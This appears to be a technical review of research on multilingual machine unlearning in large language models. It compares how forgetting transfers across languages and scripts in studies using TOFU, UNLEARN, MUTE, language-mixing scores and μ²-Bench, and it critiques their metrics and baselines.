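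Farashah and colleagues saw signs of this shortcut. Without a penalty for changing how it responded to unrelated questions, the model gave neutral answers to those too. The penalty used questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so it didn't directly protect multiple-choice questions about people. A fairer test would add questions in the same format that have a specific nationality as the correct answer. If the model still chose "Unknown", it would have learned to choose that option in any language rather than forgotten anything.

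Two other results make the size of the effect uncertain. The original model's bias differed between languages, so some had more room to improve. Japanese showed large improvements for nearly every unlearning language, but perplexity on Japanese text also rose significantly, which suggests that some of the change came from damage to the model's Japanese.

### A check on three more models

In a third study, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested whether these patterns hold with other models and a different method. They unlearned 20 TOFU authors from Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, the predecessor of Aya-Expanse. They used their own method, UNLEARN, which removes directions from the weights. Human reviewers approved at least 93% of the sampled translations in every language.

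Lizzo and Heck don't state which languages the models learned the facts in. The forgetting test is TOFU's forget quality, a p-value that must exceed 0.1 to pass. Before unlearning, every model failed it by a huge margin in every language, so the facts had some effect in all of them. A dash marks a language they left out because the model wasn't built for it.

| Unlearned in | Asked in | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
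|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.315 |
| English | Spanish | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| English | Italian | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.263 |
| English | Hindi, Roman letters | 0.174 | – | 0.149 |
| English | Hindi, native script | 0.040 | – | 0.040 |
| English | Chinese, Roman letters | – | below 0.001 | 0.153 |
| English | Chinese, native script | – | below 0.001 | 0.046 |
| Hindi, native script | English | 0.002 | – | 0.008 |
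| Hindi, Roman letters | English | 0.112 | – | 0.134 |

English worked as a pivot for Spanish and Italian in all three models. It also worked for Hindi written in Roman letters, but not for Hindi in its native script. Because the language is the same, this is good evidence that script has an effect. Forgetting in native-script Hindi didn't transfer to English, while forgetting in romanized Hindi barely passed the test for transfer.

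The pass mark makes some of these differences look larger than they are. For native-script Hindi, English unlearning raised Llama 3's p-value from below 0.0000000000000001 to 0.040, which still fails but is much closer to passing than to the original model's value. The Mixtral results for Chinese are not very informative, because the model's utility in Chinese was only 0.05 before unlearning and it failed the test even when the forget examples were in Chinese.

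Unlearning in English also reduced utility more in Hindi than in English. Llama 3's utility fell from 0.62 to 0.60 in English and from 0.41 to 0.28 in native-script Hindi. A Hindi speaker would get a noticeably worse model that had still not fully forgotten the authors.

Lizzo and Heck argue that passing a test in one language therefore doesn't guarantee privacy. Their comparison of methods also raises a doubt about the other two studies. DPO and gradient difference both failed the test by enormous margins when learning and unlearning were judged only in English, although they had seemed to work well in English in the experiments on Qwen and Aya-Expanse.

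This is probably because forget quality compares the right answer with wrong ones. In Farashah and colleagues' experiment, gradient difference cut the probability of the right English answers to zero. But the truth ratio, which divides the probability of wrong answers by that of right ones and is used to calculate forget quality, rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.67 in the retain-only model. Unlearning had made the wrong answers less likely too, so the right ones were still favored by almost as much as before.

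### Agreement and differences

In all three studies, English forget examples removed some knowledge in other languages but left a lot in at least one. Transfer also depended on direction. Unlearning generally transferred well between languages written in the Latin alphabet and poorly for Hindi and Chinese in their native scripts, with Korean as the main exception.

Script was a better predictor than language family of how far unlearning in English carried over to other languages. Turkish lost more than Russian in Qwen, and Indonesian lost more than Russian in Aya-Expanse, even though Russian is related to English and the other two aren't. Turkish and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet, while Russian uses Cyrillic. Hindi also passed when romanized but failed in its native script.

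Author names may explain much of this. A TOFU question usually identifies its author by name, and a name such as Carmen Montenegro normally keeps its spelling in Turkish, German or Indonesian but not in Russian, Chinese or Hindi. If unlearning teaches the model to react to the written form of the name, the effect will carry over to languages that keep the spelling. Researchers could test this by keeping the names in Latin letters in the Russian and Chinese questions. These studies cover too few languages to show whether this explanation is right, but Skow and colleagues tested 173 others, which allows a broader comparison.

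The studies differ most in how far forgetting spread. The number of learning languages seems to explain little of this, since English worked about equally well as a pivot for German and Turkish in Qwen whether the model had learned the facts in one language or five. The unlearning method mattered more, as unlearning in English in Aya-Expanse removed 61% of the access in other languages with the KL penalty but only 16% with NPO.

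How well unlearning transferred between languages also depended on the model. With the same method, unlearning in English removed 46% of what Gemma had learned in Chinese but none of what Qwen had learned in it. In January 2026 experiments, Lizzo and Heck found that transfer generally improved from Llama 3 to Llama 4 and from Mixtral to the newer Magistral, which they attribute to the newer models' stronger multilingual abilities. Gemma fits that explanation, since it could already answer most German questions about authors it had been trained on only in English.

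Finally, the scores measure different things. Xiang and colleagues graded written answers, while Farashah and colleagues averaged the probability of each token. After English unlearning with gradient difference, their Japanese score fell from 0.91 to 0.57. This seemingly modest drop could reflect very different amounts of forgetting. If every token of a 20-token answer had a probability of 0.57, the chance of producing the whole answer would be about 1 in 76,000, compared with 15% at 0.91, and a Japanese user would find essentially none of the facts. The same average could also mean that the model had lost about half of the facts and kept the rest intact, so the user could still find those.

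## Editing shared subspaces and layers so that forgetting carries over

In most experiments so far, the dependable way to make a model forget in another language was to add forget examples in that language. Two methods from early 2026 instead edit a different part of the model. Both assume that a model uses some of the same weights to handle a fact in different languages, so editing those weights should affect every language. Ordinary unlearning may miss these shared weights, since Xiang and colleagues found that it mostly changes the later layers.

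Lizzo and Heck use UNLEARN, the method behind their Spanish, Italian and Hindi results, to look for shared directions in the weights. With MUTE, described in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu look for a layer that processes languages similarly and edit only that layer. A later method, *QR-Erase* (2026), combines subspace removal with layer selection.

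### How UNLEARN removes a subspace

A subspace here is a small set of directions in the space of a model's weights. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, introduced the method for English tasks such as school math. It has three steps:

1. Start from random weights and train one layer at a time on the material to forget, keeping the other layers frozen. Each layer gives a matrix $T_i$ with only a few directions (16 in the main 2024 experiments).
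2. Do the same for similar material that the model should keep, which gives $T_o$. Remove from $T_i$ whatever overlaps with $T_o$.
3. Subtract what remains of $T_i$ from the original model's weights.

The projection happens in the second step. It splits each matrix into its singular vectors, which are its separate directions. If $a_k$ is one of the directions in $T_i$ and the $b_j$ are those in $T_o$, what remains of $a_k$ is

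$$a_k'=a_k-\sum_{j}\frac{a_k\cdot b_j}{\lVert b_j\rVert^2}\,b_j$$

An invented example in two dimensions shows how the same formula can separate languages. Suppose the first coordinate is a direction that English and Hindi share, and the second is specific to English. The model's weights are $W=(6,5)$. Training on a fact in English gives $t_E=(4,3)$, and training on it in Hindi gives $t_H=(4,0)$, leaving out any directions specific to Hindi. Removing the overlap with Hindi from the English vector gives

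$$t_E'=(4,3)-\frac{16}{16}(4,0)=(0,3)$$

Subtracting $(0,3)$ from the weights gives $(6,2)$. This damages the English version of the fact but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the model could still answer a question in Hindi. Subtracting the overlap, $(4,0)$, gives $(2,5)$ and affects both languages.

The method projects only the task matrix and then subtracts the result from the weights $W$, so the amount it removes depends on how large the trained matrix is. Lizzo and Heck call this subspace projection, but projecting $W$ itself away from the shared direction would give $(0,5)$.

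The same arithmetic limits how well the method can protect other knowledge. If a retained fact also lies along the shared direction, protecting it fully leaves nothing of the shared part to subtract. The 2024 experiments ran into this with arithmetic, which overlaps heavily with GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Without protection for GSM8K, removing arithmetic cut its score from 0.991 to 0.028. With protection, the score fell only to 0.825. A later version, described by Lizzo and Heck, allows a compromise:

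$$W'=W-\alpha T_i'-(1-\alpha)T_i$$

With $\alpha=1$ it subtracts only the part that doesn't overlap, and with $\alpha=0$ it subtracts everything.

Lizzo and Heck don't explain why subtracting one of these matrices from the pretrained weights removes the right knowledge. The reason isn't obvious, because the matrices come from a network that starts with random weights, and two networks trained from different starting points usually represent the same information along different directions.

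### UNLEARN against the baselines

Lizzo and Heck compared UNLEARN with six other methods on translated TOFU, using 20 forget authors. They don't state the learning languages. The table gives Llama 3's results after unlearning in English only. A forget quality above 0.1 counts as a pass.

| Method | Utility, English | Forget quality, English | Utility, Spanish | Forget quality, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
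| Before unlearning | 0.62 | below 0.001 | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
| DPO | 0.54 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | below 0.001 | 0.00 | below 0.001 |
| KL minimization | 0.00 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.029 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.084 | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.257 | 0.51 | 0.197 |

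KL minimization adds a penalty for diverging from the original model, and FLAT trains only on forget data. UNLEARN is the only method that passes in either language, and the only one that passes in Mixtral and Aya 23.

This lead is less convincing because the baselines look unusually weak. Unlearning in English with gradient difference nearly destroyed Llama 3's utility in Spanish, but in the experiment by Farashah and colleagues, the same method lowered scores for retained authors in other languages by only 0.05 to 0.10. With 10 forget authors, NPO left a utility of 0.23, compared with 0.57 in the test by Fan and colleagues on an older Llama model. Two of the utility scores for gradient difference (0.0439 and 0.4914) are also identical for Mixtral and Aya 23, which suggests a copying error.

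The size of the forget set matters too. Leaving learning aside, NPO passed in English with forget qualities of 0.79 for 2 forget authors and 0.63 for 10, compared with 0.30 and 0.32 for UNLEARN, but NPO reduced utility more.

UNLEARN also worked with Spanish or Italian forget examples. Across the three models, forgetting passed from these languages to each other and to English in 11 of 12 cases. It never passed from them to Hindi or Chinese, even when those were written in Roman letters. In Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which Lizzo and Heck treat as English-only, no method carried forgetting from English to Spanish. The approach therefore depends on the model having something shared between the languages to remove.

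### The shared subspace

All of these results come from subtracting a subspace found in a single language. To test the shared subspace separately, Lizzo and Heck extracted a subspace from each language version of the forget set and took the overlap. Removing the overlap made the model pass the forgetting test in every language. Removing the rest of one language's subspace caused forgetting mainly in that language.

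This is the best evidence that one edit can reach all the languages, but Lizzo and Heck give the results only in plots. They also describe the side effects inconsistently, writing in the abstract that removing the shared subspace harms all languages but in the main text that utility stays strong.

In another experiment, they unlearned in every language version except the one they tested. These are the forget qualities for Llama 4:

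| Asked in | Best single other version | All other versions | Same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.254 | 0.310 | 0.369 |
| Spanish | 0.218 | 0.423 | 0.493 |
| Italian | 0.293 | 0.350 | 0.460 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| Hindi, Roman letters | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.267 |

Unlearning in several languages helped most in Spanish and raised native-script Hindi above the pass mark. But the forget set for the Hindi test apparently included the same facts in romanized Hindi, so only the script was held out. Lizzo and Heck report an improvement for every held-out language, but Spanish in Aya 23 is an exception. Its forget quality was 0.165 after unlearning in all the other versions, lower than the 0.248 after unlearning in English alone.

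### How MUTE chooses a layer

Li and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and BLOOM-7b1 on exam questions in all the languages they would test, so this training included every held-out language. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and its professional translations. High school chemistry, with 203 questions per language, was the forget set and stood in for hazardous knowledge. History and law made up the retain set.

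The unlearning languages were English, Spanish and Portuguese. That left four held-out languages for Llama, nine for Qwen and five for BLOOM.

To find a suitable layer, they give the model the same chemistry questions in different languages and record the activations at every layer. They then work through these steps:

1. Measure how similarly the layer organizes the questions in each pair of languages. The measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts with one table per language showing how similar each question's activations are to every other question's. It compares the two tables and gives 1 if they show the same pattern.
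2. Average CKA over the language pairs to get the layer's alignment.
3. Measure how strongly the layer groups text by language. This score, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), is the average similarity between different questions in the same language minus the average similarity between different questions in different languages. A score near zero means that the language makes little difference.
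4. Keep the layers that have at least average alignment and an LRDS no higher than $\alpha$ times the lowest score of any layer.
5. Pick one of these layers according to the unlearning method.

In symbols, the CKA score for two languages is

$$CKA=\frac{HSIC(K,L)}{\sqrt{HSIC(K,K)\,HSIC(L,L)}}$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the two similarity tables and HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly they agree.

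For Llama, $\alpha=2.5$ selects layers 8 to 23 of 32. Li and colleagues use layer 9 for RMU and SimNPO because they want the earliest layer where alignment peaks. The third method, SLUG, changes the attention weights of one layer in a single step. By their rule, SLUG should use the deepest selected layer, 23, but they use layer 20.

The procedure also leaves room for judgment, since Li and colleagues recommend choosing $\alpha$ by looking at the curves. Its value ranges from 1.5 for Qwen to 4.4 for BLOOM. Lowering it by 0.5 for Llama shrinks the region to layers 8 to 17, which would exclude layer 20.

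### Results by layer

The table shows Llama's average accuracy, in percent, after RMU edited a single layer. Its held-out languages were German, French, Hindi and Italian.

| Edited layer | Chemistry: unlearning languages | Chemistry: held-out languages | History and law: unlearning languages | History and law: held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 73 | 69 | 52 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 47 | 3 |
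| 4 | 1 | 1 | 62 | 32 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 65 | 47 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 50 |
| 30 | 77 | 72 | 69 | 52 |

At layers 9 and 16, forgetting carried over fully to the held-out languages, with only a small loss in history and law. Hindi chemistry accuracy fell from 64% to 0% at both layers, even though Hindi is not closely related to the languages used for unlearning and has a different script.

The collapse at layer 2 mainly affected the held-out languages. Li and colleagues conclude that early layers hold basic language abilities. The retain set probably matters too. Its examples were only in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so nothing in training directly protected German or Hindi.

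At layer 30, the edit barely changed the model. The probability of the right chemistry answer in English, read from the model's internal activations, rose from 29.39% to 29.42%. Li and colleagues chose their settings at the target layer, but say that other learning rates, penalties and training lengths didn't help at layer 30 either.

The results for the other models and methods give less support to the selection rule. In Qwen, the rule picked layer 19, and editing that layer lowered average chemistry accuracy from 43% to 16%. Editing layer 12, which was outside the selected region, lowered it to 2%. Accuracy in history and law was 12% after the layer 12 edit and 13% after the layer 19 edit. Layer 23, which Li and colleagues present as a deep layer where unlearning fails, was inside the selected region.

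The BLOOM results are weak evidence because the model's accuracy before unlearning was only 14% in chemistry and 8% in history and law. Layers 2 and 5 gave nearly the same results.

With SimNPO on Llama, layer 3 did about as well as the chosen layer 9. Both brought chemistry accuracy below 1%, and average accuracy in history and law was 60% with layer 3 and 59% with layer 9. SLUG did poorly everywhere. At layer 20, its accuracy was 35% in chemistry and 31% in history and law, and at layer 9 both fell to zero.

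The experiments therefore show that editing a single layer can make a model forget in other languages too, and that RMU's results depend heavily on which layer is edited, but not that CKA and LRDS find the best layer.

#### Missing baselines

Li and colleagues compared MUTE only with gradient ascent on all layers, using the same three unlearning languages. After gradient ascent, the model scored 1% on chemistry and 20% on history and law, or 56% and 62% with a lower learning rate. After MUTE with RMU, it scored 1% on chemistry and 55% on history and law.

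That is a clear improvement on gradient ascent, but the comparison changes both the method and the number of edited layers. Running SimNPO on all layers with the same forget examples would be a fairer test, because it would show how much of the success comes from editing one layer and how much from using a better method.

#### Accuracy below guessing

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows no chemistry should get about 25% right by guessing. After unlearning, Llama got 0% to 2%. Even the original model, before any training on these questions, scored only 12% on chemistry in English. The score therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model answers in the expected format.

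Li and colleagues argue from the model's internal activations that the knowledge was really removed. After the edit at layer 9, the probability of the right answer in English fell to 1.5%. Before any training on the questions, it was 23%, about what guessing would give. A drop this far below guessing suggests that the model stopped producing answer options for chemistry questions, and it could still know the answers. Trying to restore the knowledge through retraining, or to extract it, would be a better test.

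### Languages, side effects and cost

UNLEARN needs forget examples in only one language for forgetting to carry over to others written in the Latin alphabet, but one language wasn't enough for Hindi or Chinese in their native scripts. MUTE used three languages. Replacing them with German, French and Italian worked equally well on Llama, but Li and colleagues didn't test MUTE with only one or two. Skow and colleagues instead choose unlearning languages by how well those languages should cover the rest.

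The held-out languages may also have influenced where the edit was made. They certainly did for the shared subspace, which Lizzo and Heck extracted from every language they tested. Using that subspace in practice would require the forget set in all those languages, so it would not reduce the amount of translation needed. Their single-language results avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues say in one place that they averaged CKA over all supported languages, and in another that they used only the unlearning languages. If the first is right, a developer would need the chemistry questions in every supported language to choose the layer, though not to train the model. Including the held-out languages would probably have had little effect on the scores, since they would have affected only the choice of layer.

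Both methods can damage other knowledge stored in the same place. After UNLEARN in English, Aya 23's utility fell from 0.55 to 0.50 in English, but from 0.39 to 0.26 in native-script Hindi and from 0.27 to 0.15 in Chinese characters. The protection step helps only with material that the developer thinks to include. In Lizzo and Heck's 2024 tests, removing one question-answering task cut the score on a similar task from 0.680 to 0.263, but only to 0.628 when they protected the similar task.

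MUTE's side effects look smaller, but they were tested on history and law, which are far from chemistry. Physics or biology questions would be a harder test, as would writing tasks in the held-out languages.

Neither group reports running times. UNLEARN trains the layers one after another, so a 32-layer model needs 32 rounds of training for each language version, plus more for the material to protect. Finding a subspace shared by five versions would take 160 rounds. Each round takes fairly little compute because it trains only a narrow matrix, and in the 2024 tests 4 directions worked nearly as well as 16.

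MUTE should need less compute. Choosing Llama's layer takes at most one pass through the model for each of 1,421 questions, and RMU then trains one layer for 500 steps. Because RMU's loss depends only on the activations at layer 9, training doesn't need to run the 23 layers after it. SimNPO saves less because it computes its loss from the final answer and must backpropagate through all of those layers.

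## Scoring a fact across languages: language mixing, knowledge-level scores and μ²-Bench

After MUTE, Llama scored far below chance on chemistry questions, which suggests that the edit changed how the model answered as well as what it knew. A change of language can also be mistaken for lost knowledge, because a test may mark a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected language. A group at Seoul National University worked on this problem in three papers between October 2025 and September 2026, the last of which is μ²-Bench.

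### Models that switch language

In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught models seven facts about each of 40 invented people, such as their birthday, religion and job. They trained the models in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean until the models gave nearly every answer word for word. They then applied gradient ascent or gradient difference, using forget examples only in English. The exact-match scores on the forget set are all multiples of 1/14, so it probably covered only two people, with 14 questions per language.

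After unlearning with English forget examples, Qwen2-7B was tested in English, German, Korean and Russian. It gave no correct answers about the people it was meant to forget, as measured by both exact match and word overlap. Its scores for the people it should have remembered were also close to zero in all four languages, so the result doesn't show that the English examples removed only the intended facts.

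When asked in German about the education of a person named Melanie Ball, the model answered in Chinese that Ball had graduated from high school, which was correct.

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) had already named this behavior "language confusion" in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. It can affect a whole reply, single lines or single words, and it also occurs without unlearning. When users wrote in their own language, Llama 3 70B kept every line of its reply in that language only 46% of the time, compared with 99% for Llama 3.1. In the unlearning experiment, though, the models had answered almost perfectly in all five languages before unlearning, so the unlearning must have caused the switch.

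#### The N-Mix score

Language detectors are unreliable on short or mixed text. Marchisio and colleagues checked only lines of more than four words for this reason. Hwang and colleagues instead cut each reply into overlapping runs of $n$ words and detect the language of every run:

$$\text{N-Mix}(S_n)=100\times\frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{s\in S_n}\mathbb{1}\{\text{language of } s\neq\text{language of the question}\}$$

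Here $S_n$ is the set of runs of length $n$, and the final score is the average over $n$ = 3, 4, 5 and 6. A reply in the language of the question scores about 0, and one entirely in another language scores about 100.

After unlearning in English only, Qwen2 scored 100 for questions in English, German and Russian, 96 for Korean and 0 for Chinese. Llama 3.1, which had learned its facts in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, answered English questions in Spanish and scored 99 on them. It scored 9 in German and 1 or less in the other three languages. Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English, hardly switched languages.

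Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models reduced the forget loss by switching languages. The loss penalizes the English words of an answer, so a model that links its languages closely can reduce it by using the equivalent Chinese or Spanish words. A model that works mainly in English has to use different English words instead.

This explains the English results fairly well, but not why Qwen2 also answered German and Russian questions in Chinese, even though unlearning had never penalized German or Russian words. It's also odd that gradient difference didn't prevent the switch, since it trains the model to give the retained answers in English. Its results were almost identical to gradient ascent's, so the retain term seems to have had little effect.

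The switching almost disappeared when the forget set covered all five learning languages, with an average N-Mix of 0.4 for Qwen2. N-Mix was also close to zero when Qwen2 had learned the facts only in English. In these experiments, whole replies changed language when the model had learned the facts in several languages and unlearned them in one. N-Mix would also be useful in Lu and Koehn's fake news experiment, where a change in the language of the answers might explain why some false answers became more common.

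### Why word overlap can't detect forgetting

An unlearned model can put a single foreign word in an otherwise English answer. In the μ²-Bench experiments, Gemma3-12B had learned that the biggest fear of an invented person called Terrance Costa was the fear of wolves. Hwang and colleagues used NPO to make the model unlearn this, then asked about it in English. The model replied that his biggest fear was "the Fear of lobos", using the Spanish word for wolves. Spanish was not a learning or unlearning language in any of these experiments. Mixing can therefore occur even when the forget set covers every language in which the model learned the fact, as it did here.

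Exact match marks this reply wrong and counts the fact as forgotten. ROUGE-L, the usual measure of word overlap, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The reference answer is "Terrance Costa's biggest fear is fear of wolves", and the reply matches seven of its eight words in order, with "lobos" in place of "wolves". A reply with "snakes" instead would get exactly the same score, although only the "lobos" reply shows that the model remembers the fact. If the whole reply is in another language, the overlap drops to about zero, which counts as complete forgetting.

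N-Mix isn't much help with single words either. The reply has nine words, and "lobos" is the last, so only one run of each length contains it. Even if the detector flagged all four runs, the score would be only 19. The word-level test from Marchisio and colleagues would miss it, because for languages written in the Latin alphabet, the test looks for characters from other scripts.

The solution is to judge a reply by its content, whatever its language. Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each of Qwen2's replies contained the required fact. The table compares the resulting scores with word-overlap scores after English-only unlearning with gradient difference. All scores run from 0 to 1.

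| Asked in | Forget set: word overlap | Forget set: judge | Retain set: word overlap | Retain set: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Word overlap was wrong in both directions here. It exaggerated the forgetting and made a mostly intact model look ruined.

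Some of the correct answers in the forget set were probably lucky guesses. Gender had only two options, and religion and education had three each, so guessing at random from the lists of values would get about 20% of the seven questions right. That is about three questions out of 14, whereas Qwen2 answered seven correctly on average.

A change of language doesn't prove that the model has retained the fact, either, so the language and content of a reply need separate checks. When asked in English about the job of a person who was a pilot, Llama 3.1 replied in Spanish that the person was an accountant. Terrance Costa's mother was a teacher, but Gemma gave her job as *jardineira*, Portuguese for gardener.

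### Following one fact across languages

Even with a reliable judge, an average for each language can hide a surviving copy of a fact. Suppose a model learned about Terrance Costa in four languages and then unlearned four of the facts in all of them. In this invented example, each fact survives in one language:

| Fact | English | German | Indonesian | Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest fear: wolves | forgotten | forgotten | known | forgotten |
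| Favorite drink: tea | known | forgotten | forgotten | forgotten |
| Hobby: reading | forgotten | known | forgotten | forgotten |
| Mother's job: teacher | forgotten | forgotten | forgotten | known |

The model still reveals all four facts to anyone who asks in all four languages, even though it gets only 25% of the answers right in each. For example, it answers the question about the wolves correctly in Indonesian. A model that forgot three of the facts in every language and kept the fourth in every language would also score 25% in each, but it would reveal only one fact.

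Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose two scores that treat a fact in all its languages as one unit. Both start with whether the model still gives fact $i$ in language $l$. They write $s_{i,l}=1$ if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The forgetting score of a fact is the share of languages in which the model no longer gives it:

$$S_i=1-\frac{1}{|\mathbb{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathbb{L}}s_{i,l}$$

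For the fear of wolves, this is $1-\tfrac14=0.75$. Another version uses the right answer's average per-token probability instead of the judge's verdict.

#### Knowledge Separability Score

The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) measures how well the forgetting scores separate the forget set from the retain set. Its main version, KSS-ROC, is the area under a curve that plots correctly forgotten facts against wrongly forgotten ones as the cutoff for $S_i$ changes. This area equals

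$$\text{KSS-ROC}=P(S_f>S_r)+\tfrac12P(S_f=S_r)$$

where $f$ is a random fact from the forget set and $r$ a random fact from the retain set. A score of 0.5 means that the two sets look alike, and 1 means that every forget fact has a higher forgetting score than every retained one.

KSS-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. When the forget set is small, it is more sensitive than KSS-ROC to damage to retained facts. If a model forgets all 38 facts in the forget set but also 5% of the 3,762 facts it should retain, KSS-ROC would still be above 0.97. KSS-PR would be very low, because only about one in six of the forgotten facts would belong to the forget set. Before unlearning, KSS-PR roughly equals the forget set's share of the data, so it is about 0.01 when the forget set is 1% of the data.

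#### Knowledge Persistence Score

The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) looks for facts that have disappeared in one language but survive in others. Let $F(b)$ be the forget facts that the model gets wrong in a base language $b$. The score is the share of these that it still gets right in another language $c$, averaged over a set $C$ of comparison languages:

$$\text{KPS}(b,C)=\frac{1}{|C|\,|F(b)|}\sum_{c\in C}\;\sum_{i\in F(b)}s_{i,c}$$

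A lower KPS is better. In the invented example, the model has forgotten three facts in English, but one of them survives in each of the other three languages, so KPS is 1/3.

The two example models show what these scores can and can't detect. Assume that both still know every retained fact in every language:

| Measure | Each fact survives in one language | One fact survives everywhere |
|---|---|---|
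| Right answers in each language | 25% | 25% |
| KSS-ROC | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| KPS | 0.33 | 0 |
| Facts available in at least one language | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

KSS-ROC is higher for the model that reveals everything. It also averages over languages and requires only that a forget fact have a higher forgetting score than the retained facts. KPS detects the surviving copies, but it ignores the retain set, so a broken model that answers nothing would get a perfect 0. The number in the last row, which neither score provides, may be the most useful for privacy, since someone looking for a fact needs only one language that works.

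### Results with the two scores

Hwang and colleagues tested the scores on Llama-3.1-8B, which they taught 19 facts about each of 200 invented people. The learning languages were English, Chinese, German, Russian, Bengali, Hebrew, Tamil and Albanian, and the forget examples covered the same eight. They held Afrikaans and Spanish out of both teaching and unlearning.

The table gives results for the learning languages, based on the judge's verdicts. KPS is the average over all eight base languages. The percentages are the share of people in the forget set.

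| Method | KSS-ROC, 1% | KSS-PR, 1% | KPS, 1% | KPS, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Gradient difference | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| NPO | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Pruning | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Pruning removes parts of the network that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It had the best KPS but by far the worst KSS-PR, because the model also lost many facts it should have kept.

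Larger forget sets were much harder to remove consistently. After gradient ascent on 5% of the people, a fact the model got wrong in one language was still available in another learning language 88% of the time on average, even though each of these languages had its own forget examples.

The base language also mattered. With NPO at 5%, facts forgotten in English survived in another learning language 17% of the time, compared with 40% for facts forgotten in Tamil. English is therefore the best test language for a developer who unlearns in all the learning languages and can test in only one. After English-only unlearning, it is the worst, because forgetting is strongest in English.

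NPO's KPS was lower in the two held-out languages, at 0.10 to 0.15, but this doesn't necessarily mean that NPO worked better there. KPS doesn't account for how much the model knew in those languages before unlearning, and a fact the model never knew in Afrikaans can't remain in Afrikaans afterward. Separation on KSS-ROC was weaker in the held-out languages. With the probability version and a 1% forget set, the best score was 0.76 in those languages and 0.99 in the learning languages.

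### μ²-Bench

Afrikaans and Spanish are both Indo-European languages in the Latin alphabet, so they say little about more distant languages. μ²-Bench has a wider range, with two settings and four learning languages in each:

| | Learning and unlearning languages | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | Spanish, Latvian, Chinese, Urdu |
| Setting 2 | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | English, Latvian, Korean, Urdu |

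The model gets no facts or forget examples in the held-out languages, so any fact it knows in those languages must have spread from the learning languages. Hwang and colleagues taught Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B 20 facts about each of 200 people, then had the models unlearn two, six or ten of those people (1%, 3% or 5%). They kept another 50 people out of training as a comparison group for a privacy test.

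The experiments compared gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and LingTea, whose retain loss depends on the original model's confidence in each text. Any method can make a model forget more by damaging it more, so each method's learning rate was tuned until the probability of the retained answers was about 90% of its original value. This limit applied only to the learning languages.

The seven measures of forgetting were the probability of the right answer, the share of answers that the judge accepted, four versions of KSS, and privacy leakage. Privacy leakage measures how easily an attacker can tell the forgotten people from the 50 the model never learned about, relative to a retain-only model. Its ideal value is 0. Before unlearning, it was around −100 in the learning languages. Positive values mean that the model now shows even less sign of having learned about the forgotten people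 than about those 50.

Two models, two settings and three forget shares give 12 configurations, and scoring each on seven measures gives 84 comparisons. LingTea ranked first in 58 of the 84 for the learning languages and in 72 of the 84 for the held-out languages. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unlearning in several languages needs methods designed for it.

The competing methods were not very strong, however. Gradient ascent and NPO used no retain data, so they could stay within the damage limit only by training at a low enough learning rate. Gradient difference was the only competing method that could use the retain set. Including a version of NPO with a retain loss would have better tested whether LingTea's lead came from its multilingual design.

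#### Ranking first without removing the facts

The rankings also don't measure how much the models forgot. This table gives the percentage of questions about the forget set that the models still answered correctly when the forget share was 5%. "Best other" is the lowest result among the other three methods.

| Model and setting | Learning: before | Learning: LingTea | Learning: best other | Held-out: before | Held-out: LingTea | Held-out: best other |
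|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Setting 1 | 100.0 | 94.1 | 97.5 | 79.4 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Gemma, Setting 2 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 79.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen, Setting 1 | 100.0 | 55.8 | 90.8 | 41.1 | 26.6 | 36.3 |
| Qwen, Setting 2 | 99.9 | 48.4 | 38.9 | 24.3 | 15.6 | 18.9 |

LingTea was the best method for Gemma in both settings, yet the model still knew nearly everything. In Setting 1, its correct answers in the held-out languages fell only from 79.4% to 71.3%. Random guessing from the benchmark's lists of values would get about 10% right. With that as a rough stand-in for a model that never saw these people, residual access is

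$$\frac{71.3-10}{79.4-10}\approx0.88$$

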